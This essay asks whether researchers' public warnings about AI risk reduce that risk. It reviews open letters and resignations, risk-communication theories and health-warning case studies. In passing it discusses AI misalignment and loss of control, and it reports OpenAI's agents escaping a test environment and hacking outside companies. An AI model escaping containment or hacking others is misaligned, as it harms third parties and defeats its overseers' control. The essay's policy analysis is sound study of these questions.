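# Does public communication about AI risk by researchers lower the risk? The evidence from past warnings and from AI

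## The question, and the steps from a warning to a lower risk

Public communication about AI risk is what researchers tell people outside their field, such as the general public, journalists or legislators, about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. An open letter can address all of these audiences at once. Such warnings go back more than sixty years, and since 2023 they have been frequent and had many signatories. The people who give them mostly hope to make the harm less likely, but they may not succeed. Some warnings about other technologies preceded bans and treaties, but many changed little, and a few may have hastened the danger they described.

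Warnings about AI are mainly about two dangers, misalignment and recursive self-improvement. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) explains both. In misalignment, a system's goals or behaviour diverge from what its developers intended. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems take over the design of their own successors, and each generation arrives faster than the last. Some researchers think the two together could put AI beyond human control and kill everyone. People could also deliberately use capable systems for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

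### Researchers' warnings since 1960

The worry is older than the electronic computer. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traced it to an 1863 essay by the writer Samuel Butler, and found the computing pioneer Alan Turing concluding in 1951 that people should at some stage expect machines to take control. The main public warnings by researchers since then are these:

- 1960: The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, told readers of the journal *Science* that a machine may act too fast for people to stop it, so they "had better be quite sure" of the purpose they put into it.
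- 1965: The British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines, in an "intelligence explosion". It would be the last invention people need make if it proved, in words that Gizmodo quotes, "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".
- January 2015: Signatories of the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), an open letter from a nonprofit concerned with powerful technologies, asked for research on making AI systems do what people want. It has 11,251 signatures.
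- March 2023: Signatories of the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It has 31,810 signatures.
- May 2023: In the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence from another nonprofit, the signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and they placed it "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war." Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 names at its release, among them the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.
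- October 2025: Almost 65,000 people within weeks, by the count in the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, backed a prohibition on building AI vastly more capable than humans. They wanted it to last until scientists broadly agreed that the work would be safe and controllable, and until the public strongly supported it.
- July 2026: Employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. The list stood at 1,324 names when Willison (2026) wrote about it five days later.
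- September 2026: Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in public and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", as ABC7's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported.

The requests vary considerably in precision. In March 2023 the signatories named who should act (the companies, or governments if the companies would not) and for how long. Two months later the signatories of the extinction statement named nobody and proposed no particular measure. The Center for AI Safety wanted to open up discussion and make it common knowledge that many experts took the most severe risks seriously. In July 2026 the employees asked one government to do one thing, but they were vague about the danger. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, thinks the vagueness was deliberate and right,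 because it let people sign despite disagreeing about how bad things could get.

### Why the effect is hard to measure

A hazard is something that can do harm, such as an AI model able to break into a company's computers. The risk is how likely the harm is and how large it would be. Doctors can check whether a warning about a medicine lowered the risk by counting the patients the medicine injured before and after the warning. This doesn't work for human extinction, because the count is zero both before and after the warning, and nobody would survive to record an extinction. Wiener met the same difficulty in 1960 when he considered machines that might decide when to launch a nuclear war. He wrote that nobody could train them on real experience, because enough of it "would probably see humanity already wiped out".

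Estimates of the risk from AI are informed guesses, with no record of past extinctions to check them against. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. The article also cites a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, in which the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when asked specifically about losing control of advanced AI.

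Forecasters' estimates also change when a warning comes out, but some of that change may come from what the warning reveals about existing conditions, which is not an effect of speaking out. After the July 2026 letter, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo became substantially more optimistic that people would choose wisely, though he stressed that his probabilities were "just my guesses". Mowshowitz took the revision to reflect both a possible change in what will happen and the news that hundreds of employees had been willing to sign such a letter all along.

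### The five steps

Nobody can observe a warning's final effect on the risk, so we can only check the steps that lead to it. For a warning to lower the risk, people have to notice it, believe it, rank it above other concerns and turn it into a demand or a decision, and that decision has to reduce the hazard. If any step fails, the warning can't lower the risk in this way.

Coxon's resignation did well on the first two steps, reaching people and being believed. ABC7 reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, though that figure may include many who scrolled past. Getting people to believe a warning is harder, but Hubinger and Samuel Marks, another team leader still at Anthropic, helped by publicly confirming some of his claims. Marks also wrote that more senior employees were more concerned. Earlier resignations from AI companies had mostly lacked such support from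 colleagues who stayed.

Awareness means knowing about a hazard and believing it is real. Salience is how high an issue ranks among the things people think about, vote on or spend effort on. Someone can be fully aware of the danger from AI and still vote on the price of housing. *Best practices for risk communication from the academic literature*, a review posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists "the public has other priorities" among the standard obstacles. Fear may raise an issue's salience or make people avoid thinking about it, depending partly on whether they think a remedy exists.

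The fourth step requires somebody to ask for something. The same reviewer considers "inform people about AI risk" too vague a goal because it doesn't specify an audience or an action, and suggests instead informing people to steer them into careers that reduce the risk. This goal is narrower than that of most open letters, but one could at least find out whether it was met.

People who agree about the danger can still disagree about the fifth step. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction, reviewed the July 2026 letter clause by clause. Soares welcomed its admission that society may need to buy time. The letter also mentions developing "security measures", which Soares called futile once AI systems begin to improve themselves in earnest. If Soares is right, a government could adopt every such measure without reducing the main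 hazard.

### Who could act on a warning

Individuals, other researchers, companies and governments might all act on a warning, but they have very unequal power over AI. Smokers can lower their own risk by quitting, whereas people who never use a chatbot are as exposed to an uncontrolled AI system as everyone else. Alone, they can do little except vote, give money, join a campaign or choose a different job. The forum review compares this to vaccination, where even a perfect campaign will not vaccinate people who cannot afford the vaccine, and can do harm if it blames them for going without.

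Other researchers can change what they work on, and a warning may reach them without first changing public opinion. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons, reported that within days of the January 2015 letter one of its signatories, the entrepreneur Elon Musk, announced US$10 million in grants for the research it recommended. The path from a warning to a result is seldom shorter or easier to trace, but the result here was research funding, which doesn't show whether the research lowered the risk.

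Companies have the most direct control because they build the systems, but competition makes it hard for them to slow down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) likens their situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if all held back. A company that slows down alone gives the lead to rivals who may be less careful. This pressure remains even when a company's leader believes the warnings. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed both the extinction statement and the July 2026 letter, but according to Nolan, Anthropic was still reportedly working on more powerful models that September. A government can bind every company in its territory, which is why the employees addressed one. But they noted that countries face the same competitive pressure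 as companies, so one government's decision may not be enough either.

### A worked example, with invented numbers

Suppose that each of the five steps has a 50% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held. The chance that all five hold is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 3%. If the researcher briefs a legislator who already ranks AI above other concerns, the third step is certain and the chance doubles to about 6%. If the steps have unequal chances, the weakest deserves the most attention, because raising a step from 10% to 20% doubles the overall chance, while raising one from 80% to 90% increases it by only an eighth.

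The real probabilities are unknown, and the example assumes that warnings don't affect each other. A failed warning may make people more likely to believe the next one, or it may make them tired of warnings.

It also leaves out every way a warning can make things worse. A government that hears how powerful a technology may become can decide to get it first. Good's 1965 paper contained both a warning about an ultraintelligent machine and a reason to build one early. According to Gizmodo, people who quote the paper's passage on the intelligence explosion almost always omit its opening sentence, in which Good wrote that human survival depends on building the machine early.

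To find the total effect, we therefore multiply the probability of each good or bad route by the size of its effect and add the results. Suppose, still with invented numbers, that the decision at the end of the chain would cut the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point. A 3% chance of reaching that decision lowers the expected risk by 0.03 points. If the same warning has a 1% chance of setting off a race that adds two points to the risk, that raises the expected risk by 0.02 points, and the warning still helps slightly. If the race would add four points, the increase is 0.04 points and the warning does net harm. Whether a warning helps or harms can depend on a small probability that nobody knows well.

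### What each kind of evidence can show

A before-and-after study compares the trend in an outcome before and after a warning, ideally alongside a comparison group that the warning did not concern. Of the methods here, only this one can measure the whole effect of a warning on risk, because the outcome can be the harm itself. The harm must be common enough to count, so the best examples come from medicine and consumer safety, where people who hear a warning can often act on it directly. Applying such a result to AI requires an argument for why it should hold when people are less able to do so.

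In an experiment, researchers randomly assign people to read a message, a different message or none, and then compare their answers. Because the assignment is random, the message caused any difference between the groups that is too large to be luck. This is strong evidence about how a message affects what people believe and how important they say an issue is. But the researchers show participants the message, which skips the first step, and participants usually answer within minutes and have no decision to make.

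Surveys measure awareness and salience across a whole population, and repeated surveys can track both over years. They cannot by themselves explain a change, since a rise in concern after an open letter may come from the letter, from news about AI or from people's own use of it. A list of signatures cannot replace a survey, because it does not show what the people who didn't sign think. By one count that Mowshowitz reproduces, about 4% of the staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the July 2026 letter in its first day.

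For the last two steps, most of the evidence comes from case histories. Historians and political scientists can check dates, documents and the decision-makers' stated reasons, a method called process tracing. They are trying to establish the counterfactual, or what would have happened without the warning. This is already hard to do for the events of 2026. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, and the employees' letter followed a week later. In September, the lawmakers behind three state AI laws wrote to the companies in a letter on the New York State Assembly (2026) website. They used the employees' phrase, "pace the frontier", but described the models' behaviour as a warning shot. The shared phrase suggests that the employees' letter had some influence, but the lawmakers' stated reasons suggest that they might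 have written anyway. Older cases have fuller archives, but the choice of cases is biased because historians seldom study warnings that nobody heeded about harms that never came.

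## Theories of why warnings succeed or fail

A theory is easier to test if it predicts which warnings will work, because a single case can then count against it. The theories below cover different steps between a warning and a lower risk, so several could be right at once.

### Fear with and without a remedy

The extended parallel process model is a theory of how individuals respond to fear appeals, which are messages that describe a threat in order to change what people do. According to Witte (1995), in *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, a person who meets such a message makes two judgements:

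1. Threat: How bad would the harm be, and how likely is it to happen to me? If the threat seems trivial or remote, the person stops there and the message has no effect.
2. Efficacy: Does the recommended remedy work, and could I carry it out?

People who think the remedy is adequate to the threat try to control the danger. Witte's example is someone who learns about skin cancer and starts using sunscreen. If the remedy seems inadequate, people control their fear instead, by refusing to think about the subject, denying the threat or dismissing the message as manipulation. The perceived threat determines how strongly people react, and the perceived efficacy of the remedy determines whether they try to control the danger or their fear.

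Witte calls the place where threat overtakes efficacy the critical point, and predicts that the effect of a more frightening message depends on how confident people are in the remedy. If they are confident, a more frightening message always produces more action. If they are only moderately confident, action increases with the threat up to the critical point and then collapses. If they see no remedy, a serious threat immediately produces denial.

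Offering a remedy doesn't work either if people don't perceive a threat. In 1988 US health authorities advised 80 million households to test their homes for radon, a radioactive gas that causes lung cancer. The tests were cheap and the problem fairly easy to fix, but the public hardly responded. Witte attributes this to people thinking that radon wasn't serious, or that their own homes had less of it than average. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident, European authorities tried to reassure people that local reactors were safe, but neglected the remedy. In a poll near two French nuclear plants, 11% wanted information about the risk of an accident, while 40% wanted to know what would protect the public if one happened.

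The model is harder to apply to AI because the remedy would be a law or an international agreement rather than a change of habit. Efficacy would mean believing that the law would work and that one's own vote or letter could help bring it about. Witte lists angry protests by people living near a reactor, along with denial, as ways of controlling fear. But if only governments can reduce a danger, protest may be one of the more useful things people can do. A fair test for AI should therefore count political acts. If the model is right, people who read about extinction and a workable law should be more willing to write to a legislator than people who read about extinction alone.

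### How concern spreads and fades

Most people hear a researcher's warning second-hand. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn et al., 1988) calls the scientists, journalists, campaigners, public agencies and friends who pass on news of a risk "amplification stations". Each leaves out part of the message, interprets the rest and attaches values to it, so public concern can end up much larger or smaller than the experts' estimate of the danger. Concern tends to grow with the amount of coverage, drama, disputes among experts, and symbols such as the mushroom cloud.

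People also react to what an event seems to reveal about future harm. A small accident at a nuclear reactor can cause far more public alarm than a train crash that kills many people, because people believe they understand trains, while the reactor accident suggests that nobody is in control. Kasperson and colleagues listed officials resigning on grounds of conscience among the events that could strongly signal future harm, since people may infer that managers are hiding the risks. This could partly explain why Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic attracted so much attention, although Coxon disclosed no accident.

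Reactions to a harm can spread much further than the harm itself, and some reactions add to it. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania, operators around the world shut down and restarted their plants more often for safety checks. According to Kasperson and colleagues, shutting down and restarting are by far the riskiest stages of running a reactor.

Some experimental evidence supports amplification. Jagiello and Hills (2018) describe an earlier study in which Moussaïd and colleagues passed a message about a controversial topic along a chain of people, and the risk it described grew in the retelling. The theory of social amplification is loose, though. Kasperson and colleagues left open whether it would ever predict the public's response to a new risk. A report for Britain's Health and Safety Executive, HSE (2001), found it useful for raising questions but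 not a full account of how different media affect people. Its testable claim is that, of two hazards experts consider equally dangerous, the unfamiliar and dramatic one will cause more concern.

Even strong concern may not last. The economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, gave them as follows:

1. Experts are alarmed, but the public has not noticed the problem.
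2. A dramatic event alarms the public, and people are confident of a quick solution.
3. People realise that a solution would be expensive and that many of them benefit from the arrangements causing the problem.
4. They become discouraged, avoid the subject or get bored, and another issue takes its place.
5. The problem stays in the background, with occasional revivals of interest.

The third stage can be mild if a technical fix removes the harm without taking away anything people value. For example, manufacturers found substitutes for the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. An issue is most likely to go through the whole cycle if only a minority suffers from it, a majority or a powerful minority benefits from its causes, and it is no longer exciting. AI fits this description only partly, because extinction would affect everyone. But hardly anyone suffers from it beforehand, so people have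 no daily reminder of the problem.

Downs thought a burst of public attention could have lasting effects, because governments create agencies and programmes while the public is interested, and these usually survive. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested this idea by counting 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the US government created, replaced or abolished a federal organisation. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade for these changes. In five areas, including defence, welfare and transport, activity averaged 66% higher after the peak than before it.

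The evidence is weaker than this average suggests. Housing also peaked in the 1940s, but their figures show 16 changes in the 1930s and then 13, 20 and 16 in the three decades after the peak. The environment, Downs's own example, peaked in the last decade of the data, so they could not test what came afterwards. A new agency also does not necessarily reduce a hazard. Still, if Downs is right, the lasting effect of a warning depends on what governments set up in the short time before interest fades. This matters more for AI than for poverty or pollution, because AI systems may become more dangerous while the public's attention is elsewhere.

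### How concern becomes policy

In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon proposed that governments take up an issue when three separate "streams" meet. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, describe them as the problems competing for policymakers' attention, the proposals that people inside and outside government have developed, and the political conditions of the moment. A policy window is a short period in which someone can join the three. Kingdon called the people who work to do this policy entrepreneurs.

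Proposals often come before the problem. Kingdon built on a 1972 theory of organisations that includes "solutions looking for issues to which they might be an answer", as quoted in Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026). A campaigner may therefore spend years refining a bill and wait for an accident that makes legislators want one.

*From policy theory to application*, a draft paper by Herweg, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, turns this into a testable hypothesis. An issue is more likely to reach the government's agenda if a window opens, the streams are ready and an entrepreneur promotes the change. A window can open when a disaster occurs, a measure such as unemployment gets worse, voters' mood shifts or a new government takes office. The proposals count as ready only if at least one is technically feasible, affordable and acceptable to decision-makers. The same warning should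 therefore achieve much more just after an accident than before it, provided that somebody has already drafted the law.

This theory is easy to apply too generously, because once a law has passed, a historian can always find a window in hindsight. Herweg and colleagues therefore want researchers to look also for windows that opened without any change following. The suspected laboratory origin of COVID-19 may be an example. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a list by a research group that studies AI's effects, records some efforts to ban risky virus research afterwards but no significant change in policy. Campaigners can also use a window opened by one problem to push for action on another. AI Impacts links mad cow disease to the rise in European opposition to genetically modified food in the late 1990s, although it rates the disease's relevance to those foods as low.

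After a shock, governments may not know what has happened or what they should want, so they turn to experts. Haas (1992) used the term "epistemic community" for a professional network with recognised expertise whose members share values, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy aim. These experts can explain the likely results of each option, help a government work out its interests, and narrow the list of policies it considers. Their influence lasts longest if they obtain posts in ministries and international bodies. Unlike a lobby, they would withdraw from the debate if evidence contradicted their beliefs about what causes the problem.

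By this definition, the people who signed the 2023 statement on extinction from AI were not yet an expert network, because the statement named no cause or remedy. If Haas is right, a smaller group that agreed on both should have more influence. But complete agreement may be unnecessary. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, found that the American experts who helped create the shared understanding behind nuclear arms control belonged to several factions that shared some common ground against their rivals. Haas also accepted that power limits what experts can do. In a study of economic planning after the Second World War, published in the same issue, experts could agree only on matters removed from political conflict.

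### Organised opposition

Suppose a safety rule would cost five companies $1 billion each and save 300 million people $30 each. The public would gain $9 billion and the companies would lose $5 billion, so the rule is worth having. But each company has reason to spend up to $1 billion to stop it, while nobody will spend more than $30 to support it. This example simplifies an argument the economist Mancur Olson made famous in the 1960s, that small groups with much at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake.

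Companies can give legislators a reason to wait by paying for research and advertising that make a product's danger look uncertain. They don't have to prove that the product is safe. *Cycles in environmental policy* (2020) quotes the energy economist Mark Jaccard as saying that the companies responsible for an environmental problem typically deny the threat or object to the cost of dealing with it. Herweg and colleagues, following Kingdon, likewise expect interest groups to try to block or alter proposals that governments are already considering, rather than put forward new ones.

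This strategy could backfire. According to Kasperson and colleagues, when experts argue in public about a risk that people already fear, people will probably become more concerned. If so, funded doubt should work best on dangers that are unfamiliar or seem remote. It could also succeed with legislators but fail with the public, so a test has to measure its effect on both.

Some leaders of AI companies have signed warnings, which doesn't necessarily contradict the theory, since a rule would also bind their rivals. A more demanding test is whether their companies support a specific bill with penalties.

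Concern can also become attached to one political party. Kasperson and colleagues expected that when a risk becomes central to a political conflict, partisans would take more extreme positions and interpret later evidence to fit them. Average concern could then stay the same or rise while the chance of a law supported by both parties falls. More information may not help by then. *Best practices for risk communication from the academic literature* describes three levels of debate about risk, concerning technical facts, trust in institutions, and values. Explaining the facts only suits a dispute about facts. To detect this kind of failure, researchers would have to survey supporters of each party before and after a warning and compare them.

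### Rivals who both know the danger

A warning can persuade everyone and still change nothing if they are in a prisoner's dilemma. An example with invented numbers shows what would get them out of it. Two rivals, A and B, can each race to build a dangerous technology or hold back. Each rival that races raises the chance of a catastrophe by five percentage points, and both know this. Each would lose 100 points in a catastrophe, so each decision to race gives both sides an expected loss of 5. A rival that races alone also gains a lead worth 8 points, and the other side loses 8. If both race, neither gets the lead.

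| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −13, B: +3 |
| **A races** | A: +3, B: −13 | A: −10, B: −10 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by racing and 0 by holding back. If B races, A gets −10 by racing and −13 by holding back. Racing is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B. So both race and get −10 each, although they would each have got 0 if both had held back.

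A warning can change this by changing what the two sides believe about the payoffs. Each side will hold back once it expects to lose more from its own racing than the 8 points it hopes to gain. If a warning raises the estimated risk from five percentage points per racer to seven, both still race, but if it raises the estimate to ten, both hold back. A long series of warnings might therefore appear to have no effect until the last one pushes the estimate past the threshold. But if the warnings also convince both sides that the lead is worth 15 points, they will race even at ten percentage points.

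Verification means that each side can check what the other is doing. Suppose both sides agree to hold back, and a side caught breaking the agreement while the other keeps it incurs a penalty of 4. If detection is certain, cheating brings −1 instead of +3, so it is better to hold back as long as the other side does. If inspectors would catch only half of all violations, the expected penalty is 2 and cheating brings +1, so cheating is again the better choice.

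Trust matters only after that change. In the original table, A would race even if it were certain that B would hold back. With the penalty and certain detection, A should hold back if it thinks B is more than 75% likely to do the same. It also helps to have few actors. With three rivals, each independently 90% likely to hold back, the chance that all of them would is only 73%, so A should race again, assuming that one defector does as much damage as B did. However, a small number of companies can also organise against a rule more easily, so having few actors may help a treaty but hinder a law.

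The numbers are only illustrative, because real rivals meet repeatedly and may value the lead differently. The general prediction is that when rivalry is strong, concern alone will produce speeches and research funding, but restraint will follow only if the parties can check on each other or if each believes the danger to itself outweighs the benefit of leading.

### Warnings that make the danger worse

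In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He sorted these hazards partly by the form the information takes. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details needed to carry it out. An attention hazard comes from pointing to something already public.

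The attention hazard is the least obvious of these, because it can arise from a warning that contains no secret. Someone who wants to do harm has many possible methods, most of which would fail, and experts who publicly worry about one of them narrow the search. A warning that contains nothing new can likewise draw a government into a race by showing that serious people think the technology will work.

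The risk that a warning will lead someone to pursue the danger it describes, called an attention hazard, should be greatest when capable people have not yet noticed the possibility and the warning makes it sound powerful or easy. Another warning adds little for companies already spending heavily on advanced AI. It could matter more to a government that has not started developing advanced AI, or to a criminal who learns which kind of attack experts fear most. Features such as drama and repetition help a warning reach these people as well as the public. To show that an attention hazard was real, a historian would need evidence that someone acted because of the warning, such as a memo citing it.

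### Credit for harm that never came

If a warning succeeds, the harm doesn't happen, and people may conclude that it was never going to. *What Happened To 90s Environmentalism?* (2019) describes the fear that acid rain would dissolve the faces of George Washington statues. That didn't happen, and a series of articles was later written about what had become of acid rain. Most of the sources it reviews attribute the improvement to cuts in sulphur dioxide, the main pollutant responsible. Jaccard thinks that once a threat has diminished, almost nobody can say which policies or technologies were involved.

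The size of this effect depends on whether people know about the remedy. Suppose a person thinks there is a 50% chance that a danger is real, and that a real danger would cause harm 90% of the time if nobody acted. If no harm comes and the person doesn't know that anyone acted, their estimate of the chance that the danger was real falls to 9%. If they know that a law cut the chance of harm from a real danger to 5%, their estimate falls only to 49%. A person who doesn't know about the law is likely to ignore the next warning and may support repealing the law that worked.

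When no harm follows a warning, the warning may have worked or it may have been a false alarm. To tell which, researchers have to measure a cause of the predicted harm, such as emissions of a pollutant or the number of reactors with a given fault, and check whether it fell after people acted.

### Conditions and predictions

Taken together, the theories imply that a warning's success depends heavily on circumstances that the person giving it does not control.

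| Condition | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Remedy available | People act instead of avoiding the subject, and legislators have a proposal ready when a window opens | Frightening warnings without a remedy lead to as much action |
| Cheap substitute | Opposition is weaker, and support survives once people learn the cost | Governments restrict products just as readily when they are expensive to replace |
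| Few actors | Agreements are easier to reach and check, though companies can organise against a law more easily | Agreements among many parties form and last as often |
| Visible harm | Concern rises quickly and a policy window opens, for a short time | Warnings about unseen harm change policy as often and as fast |
| Strong rivalry | Both sides accept the danger and continue, unless they can verify restraint or fear the danger more than they value the lead | Rivals stop after a warning without verification or a change in how they see the payoffs |
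| Organised opposition | Doubt and delay increase, especially when the danger seems remote | Well-funded opponents fail to delay rules as often as weak ones do |

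## Measured effects of health and safety warnings

Two of these conditions, an available remedy and a cheap substitute, held in the early 1980s, when American health officials warned parents not to give aspirin to children with flu or chickenpox. Cases fell by more than half after a few health warnings, but many others had little measured effect, and at least one may have caused deaths.

### Aspirin and Reye's syndrome

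Reye's syndrome is a rare illness that usually follows a viral infection. The child vomits, becomes confused and may fall into a coma. *Reye's Syndrome in the United States from 1981 through 1997* (Belay, Bresee and colleagues, 1999) found that 31% of the children with known outcomes died. Between 1980 and 1982, three American studies linked the syndrome to aspirin by comparing the medicines that sick children and similar healthy children had taken.

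The US Centers for Disease Control (CDC) began cautioning doctors and parents in 1980. The surgeon general, the government's leading spokesman on public health, issued an advisory in June 1982, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required a warning label from 1986. Most of the figures below come from Belay and colleagues at the CDC. The 1984 figure is an early count from the CDC's *Reye Syndrome*, and late reports would have raised it slightly.

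| Year | Reported US cases |
|---|---|
| 1980 | 555 |
| 1984 | 190 |
| 1985 and 1986 | just under 100 a year on average |
| 1987 to 1993 | at most 36 a year |
| 1994 to 1997 | at most 2 a year |

The comparison with 1980 slightly overstates the fall, because that was an unusually bad year. In the first years of monitoring, doctors reported between 250 and 550 cases annually, depending partly on which flu viruses were circulating. The 1984 count is only about a quarter below the bottom of that range, but the counts from 1987 onwards are far below it.

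Most of the fall in Reye's syndrome came before aspirin carried warning labels, so parents must have heard about the risk some other way. *Effects of Professional and Media Warnings About the Association Between Aspirin Use* (Soumerai, Ross-Degnan and Kahn, 1992) counted articles about the link in medical journals, magazines and four national newspapers. Newspapers and magazines published almost nothing about it in 1979 and 1980, but more than 30 articles in 1982. The incidence of the syndrome dropped at the same time and stayed low for three years, then fell again after a second burst of coverage in 1985. Earlier cautions from the FDA in 1976 and the CDC in 1980 got little press and had no clear effect.

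Parents' behaviour fits this account. In a 1985 telephone survey of 1,155 parents, 53% knew to avoid aspirin for these illnesses. Aspirin made up only 6% of the medicines that parents gave to children with chickenpox. Doctors also prescribed less aspirin to children between 1980 and 1985, while their prescriptions for adults did not change significantly. The warning had therefore reached parents and doctors without deterring patients who benefited from the drug.

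The aspirin makers fought the warning. One company wrote to paediatricians advising them to keep prescribing aspirin for fever, and an industry-funded group of paediatricians threatened lawsuits. About half a million government pamphlets meant for supermarkets ended up in a warehouse. But journalists covered the dispute, which kept the danger in the news for years. Soumerai and colleagues also think newspapers explained the danger better than officials. A *New York Times* headline in 1982 read "Aspirin Linked to a Children's Disease", while a government broadcast in 1985 spoke of "a possible association with medicines containing salicylate or aspirin".

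Some doctors doubt that aspirin caused Reye's syndrome. Orlowski and colleagues (2002), in *Is aspirin a cause of Reye's syndrome?*, pointed out that cases were falling well before the labels appeared, and that the syndrome also disappeared from countries where children kept taking aspirin. They suggested that a virus had mutated, or that doctors had been confusing the syndrome with inherited metabolic disorders that they could not yet recognise. *Aspirin and Reye syndrome*, another sceptical review, calls the rise and fall of the illness unexplained.

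The first of these points does not count against the warnings, because the press had carried them years before the labels appeared. Orlowski and colleagues also wrote that nobody had shown aspirin's breakdown products to be present in patients' blood, but Belay and colleagues reported them in 82% of the 531 patients with test results. Better diagnosis probably did remove some false cases, but it explains the timing in the British Isles less well. Officials there issued their warning in June 1986, four years after the American advisory, and cases declined after that.

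Doctors reported cases voluntarily, so the register missed some. The CDC received 48 reports for 1991 to 1994, while *Epidemiology of Reye's syndrome, United States, 1991-1994* (2000) estimated 284 hospital admissions. Even the higher figure is only about 71 a year, and it may include children who had other illnesses. The warnings probably caused most of the fall in cases. Parents only had to buy acetaminophen (paracetamol) instead of aspirin, at about the same price and in the same shops.

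### Putting babies to sleep on their backs

Sudden infant death syndrome is the death of a baby under one year old that remains unexplained after a full investigation. In the late 1980s researchers identified sleeping face down as a major risk factor, and most developed countries then ran campaigns asking parents to lay babies on their backs. The review *Sudden Infant Death Syndrome* reports that these deaths fell by well over 50% in most countries, with much of the fall in the first few years after a campaign began. *International time trends in sudden unexpected infant death, 1969–2012* cites a national survey in which the share of American babies sleeping on their backs rose from 17% in 1993 to 72% in 2007.

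The size of the benefit is harder to establish, because sudden infant death syndrome is a diagnosis for deaths with no known explanation, and these are easy to reclassify. If coroners start recording such deaths as suffocation, the syndrome's rate falls even if just as many babies die. The American rate fell by about a fifth, from 77.4 deaths per 100,000 births in 1995–98 to 60.8 in 1999–2001. *Temporal trends in sudden infant death syndrome in Canada* cites an analysis of death records that attributed part of this fall to changes in diagnosis. *A proof-of-concept study to construct Bayesian network decision models* reports that the total number of babies dying suddenly in their sleep has stayed constant while doctors have moved cases into other categories.

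This objection is stronger for the late 1990s and later than for the first years of the campaigns. *Assigning cause for sudden unexpected infant death* reports that deaths of older infants from other causes also began to fall after 1990. If coroners had only reclassified deaths, the other categories should have grown, unless a larger improvement hid the change. The fall in other deaths also counts against giving the campaigns all the credit, since something else was evidently saving babies too. In Canada, for example, mothers were smoking less during pregnancy and breastfeeding more.

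The campaigns probably saved many lives, though fewer than the fall in the official category suggests. As with aspirin, parents could adopt the remedy the same evening at no cost.

### Smoking after 1964

Giving up cigarettes is much harder than buying a different painkiller. On 11 January 1964 the US surgeon general, Luther Terry, published a report warning that smoking could cause lung cancer. It was front-page news across the country, and federal and state health agencies ran campaigns afterward. A year later, U.S. News & World Report's *Smoking Scare?* (1965) found that cigarette sales had dropped suddenly but then recovered, and people were smoking about as much as before.

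In *The effects of the anti-smoking campaign on cigarette consumption*, Warner (1977) fitted an equation for cigarette demand to data from before the campaign, projected it forward to estimate consumption without the campaign, and compared that estimate with actual consumption. Major events such as the 1964 report reduced consumption per person by 4 to 5% for a short time. Repeated publicity, supported by other policies, had a larger effect. Warner estimated that without it, consumption in 1975 would have been 20 to 30% higher, so the campaign had reduced consumption by 17 to 23%.

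People who worked in public health at the time were less impressed. A memo on tobacco control from BMSG (2004) describes a first phase of just under a decade, in which campaigners relied on informing and persuading people. Consumption declined only modestly, and the profession judged the response "a dismal failure". The two verdicts differ mainly in what they compare the outcome with. Smoking had been increasing before 1964, so a modest decline is a considerable achievement if the increase would otherwise have continued, though nobody can be certain of that.

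The average also hid opposite changes in different groups. *Education, Knowledge and the Evolution of Disparities in Health* (Aizer and Stroud, 2010) used records of more than 50,000 pregnant women enrolled by 12 urban hospitals between 1959 and 1966. Nearly half of the women smoked. After the report, women who had finished high school smoked less, while those who had not finished smoked more, and the total number of cigarettes smoked stayed flat. The gap between the two groups' smoking rates grew from about 5 percentage points to nearly 10 by 1966.

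Aizer and Stroud found the same pattern in some of the women's blood samples, which they checked for cotinine, a substance the body makes from nicotine. This suggests that educated women had not just become more embarrassed to admit that they smoked. Differences in income or measured intelligence did not explain the pattern either. Women who smoked at least a pack a day barely changed. Aizer and Stroud also compared the same women's pregnancies before and after the report. Both groups smoked somewhat less after it, but high-school graduates cut their daily cigarettes by about twice as much.

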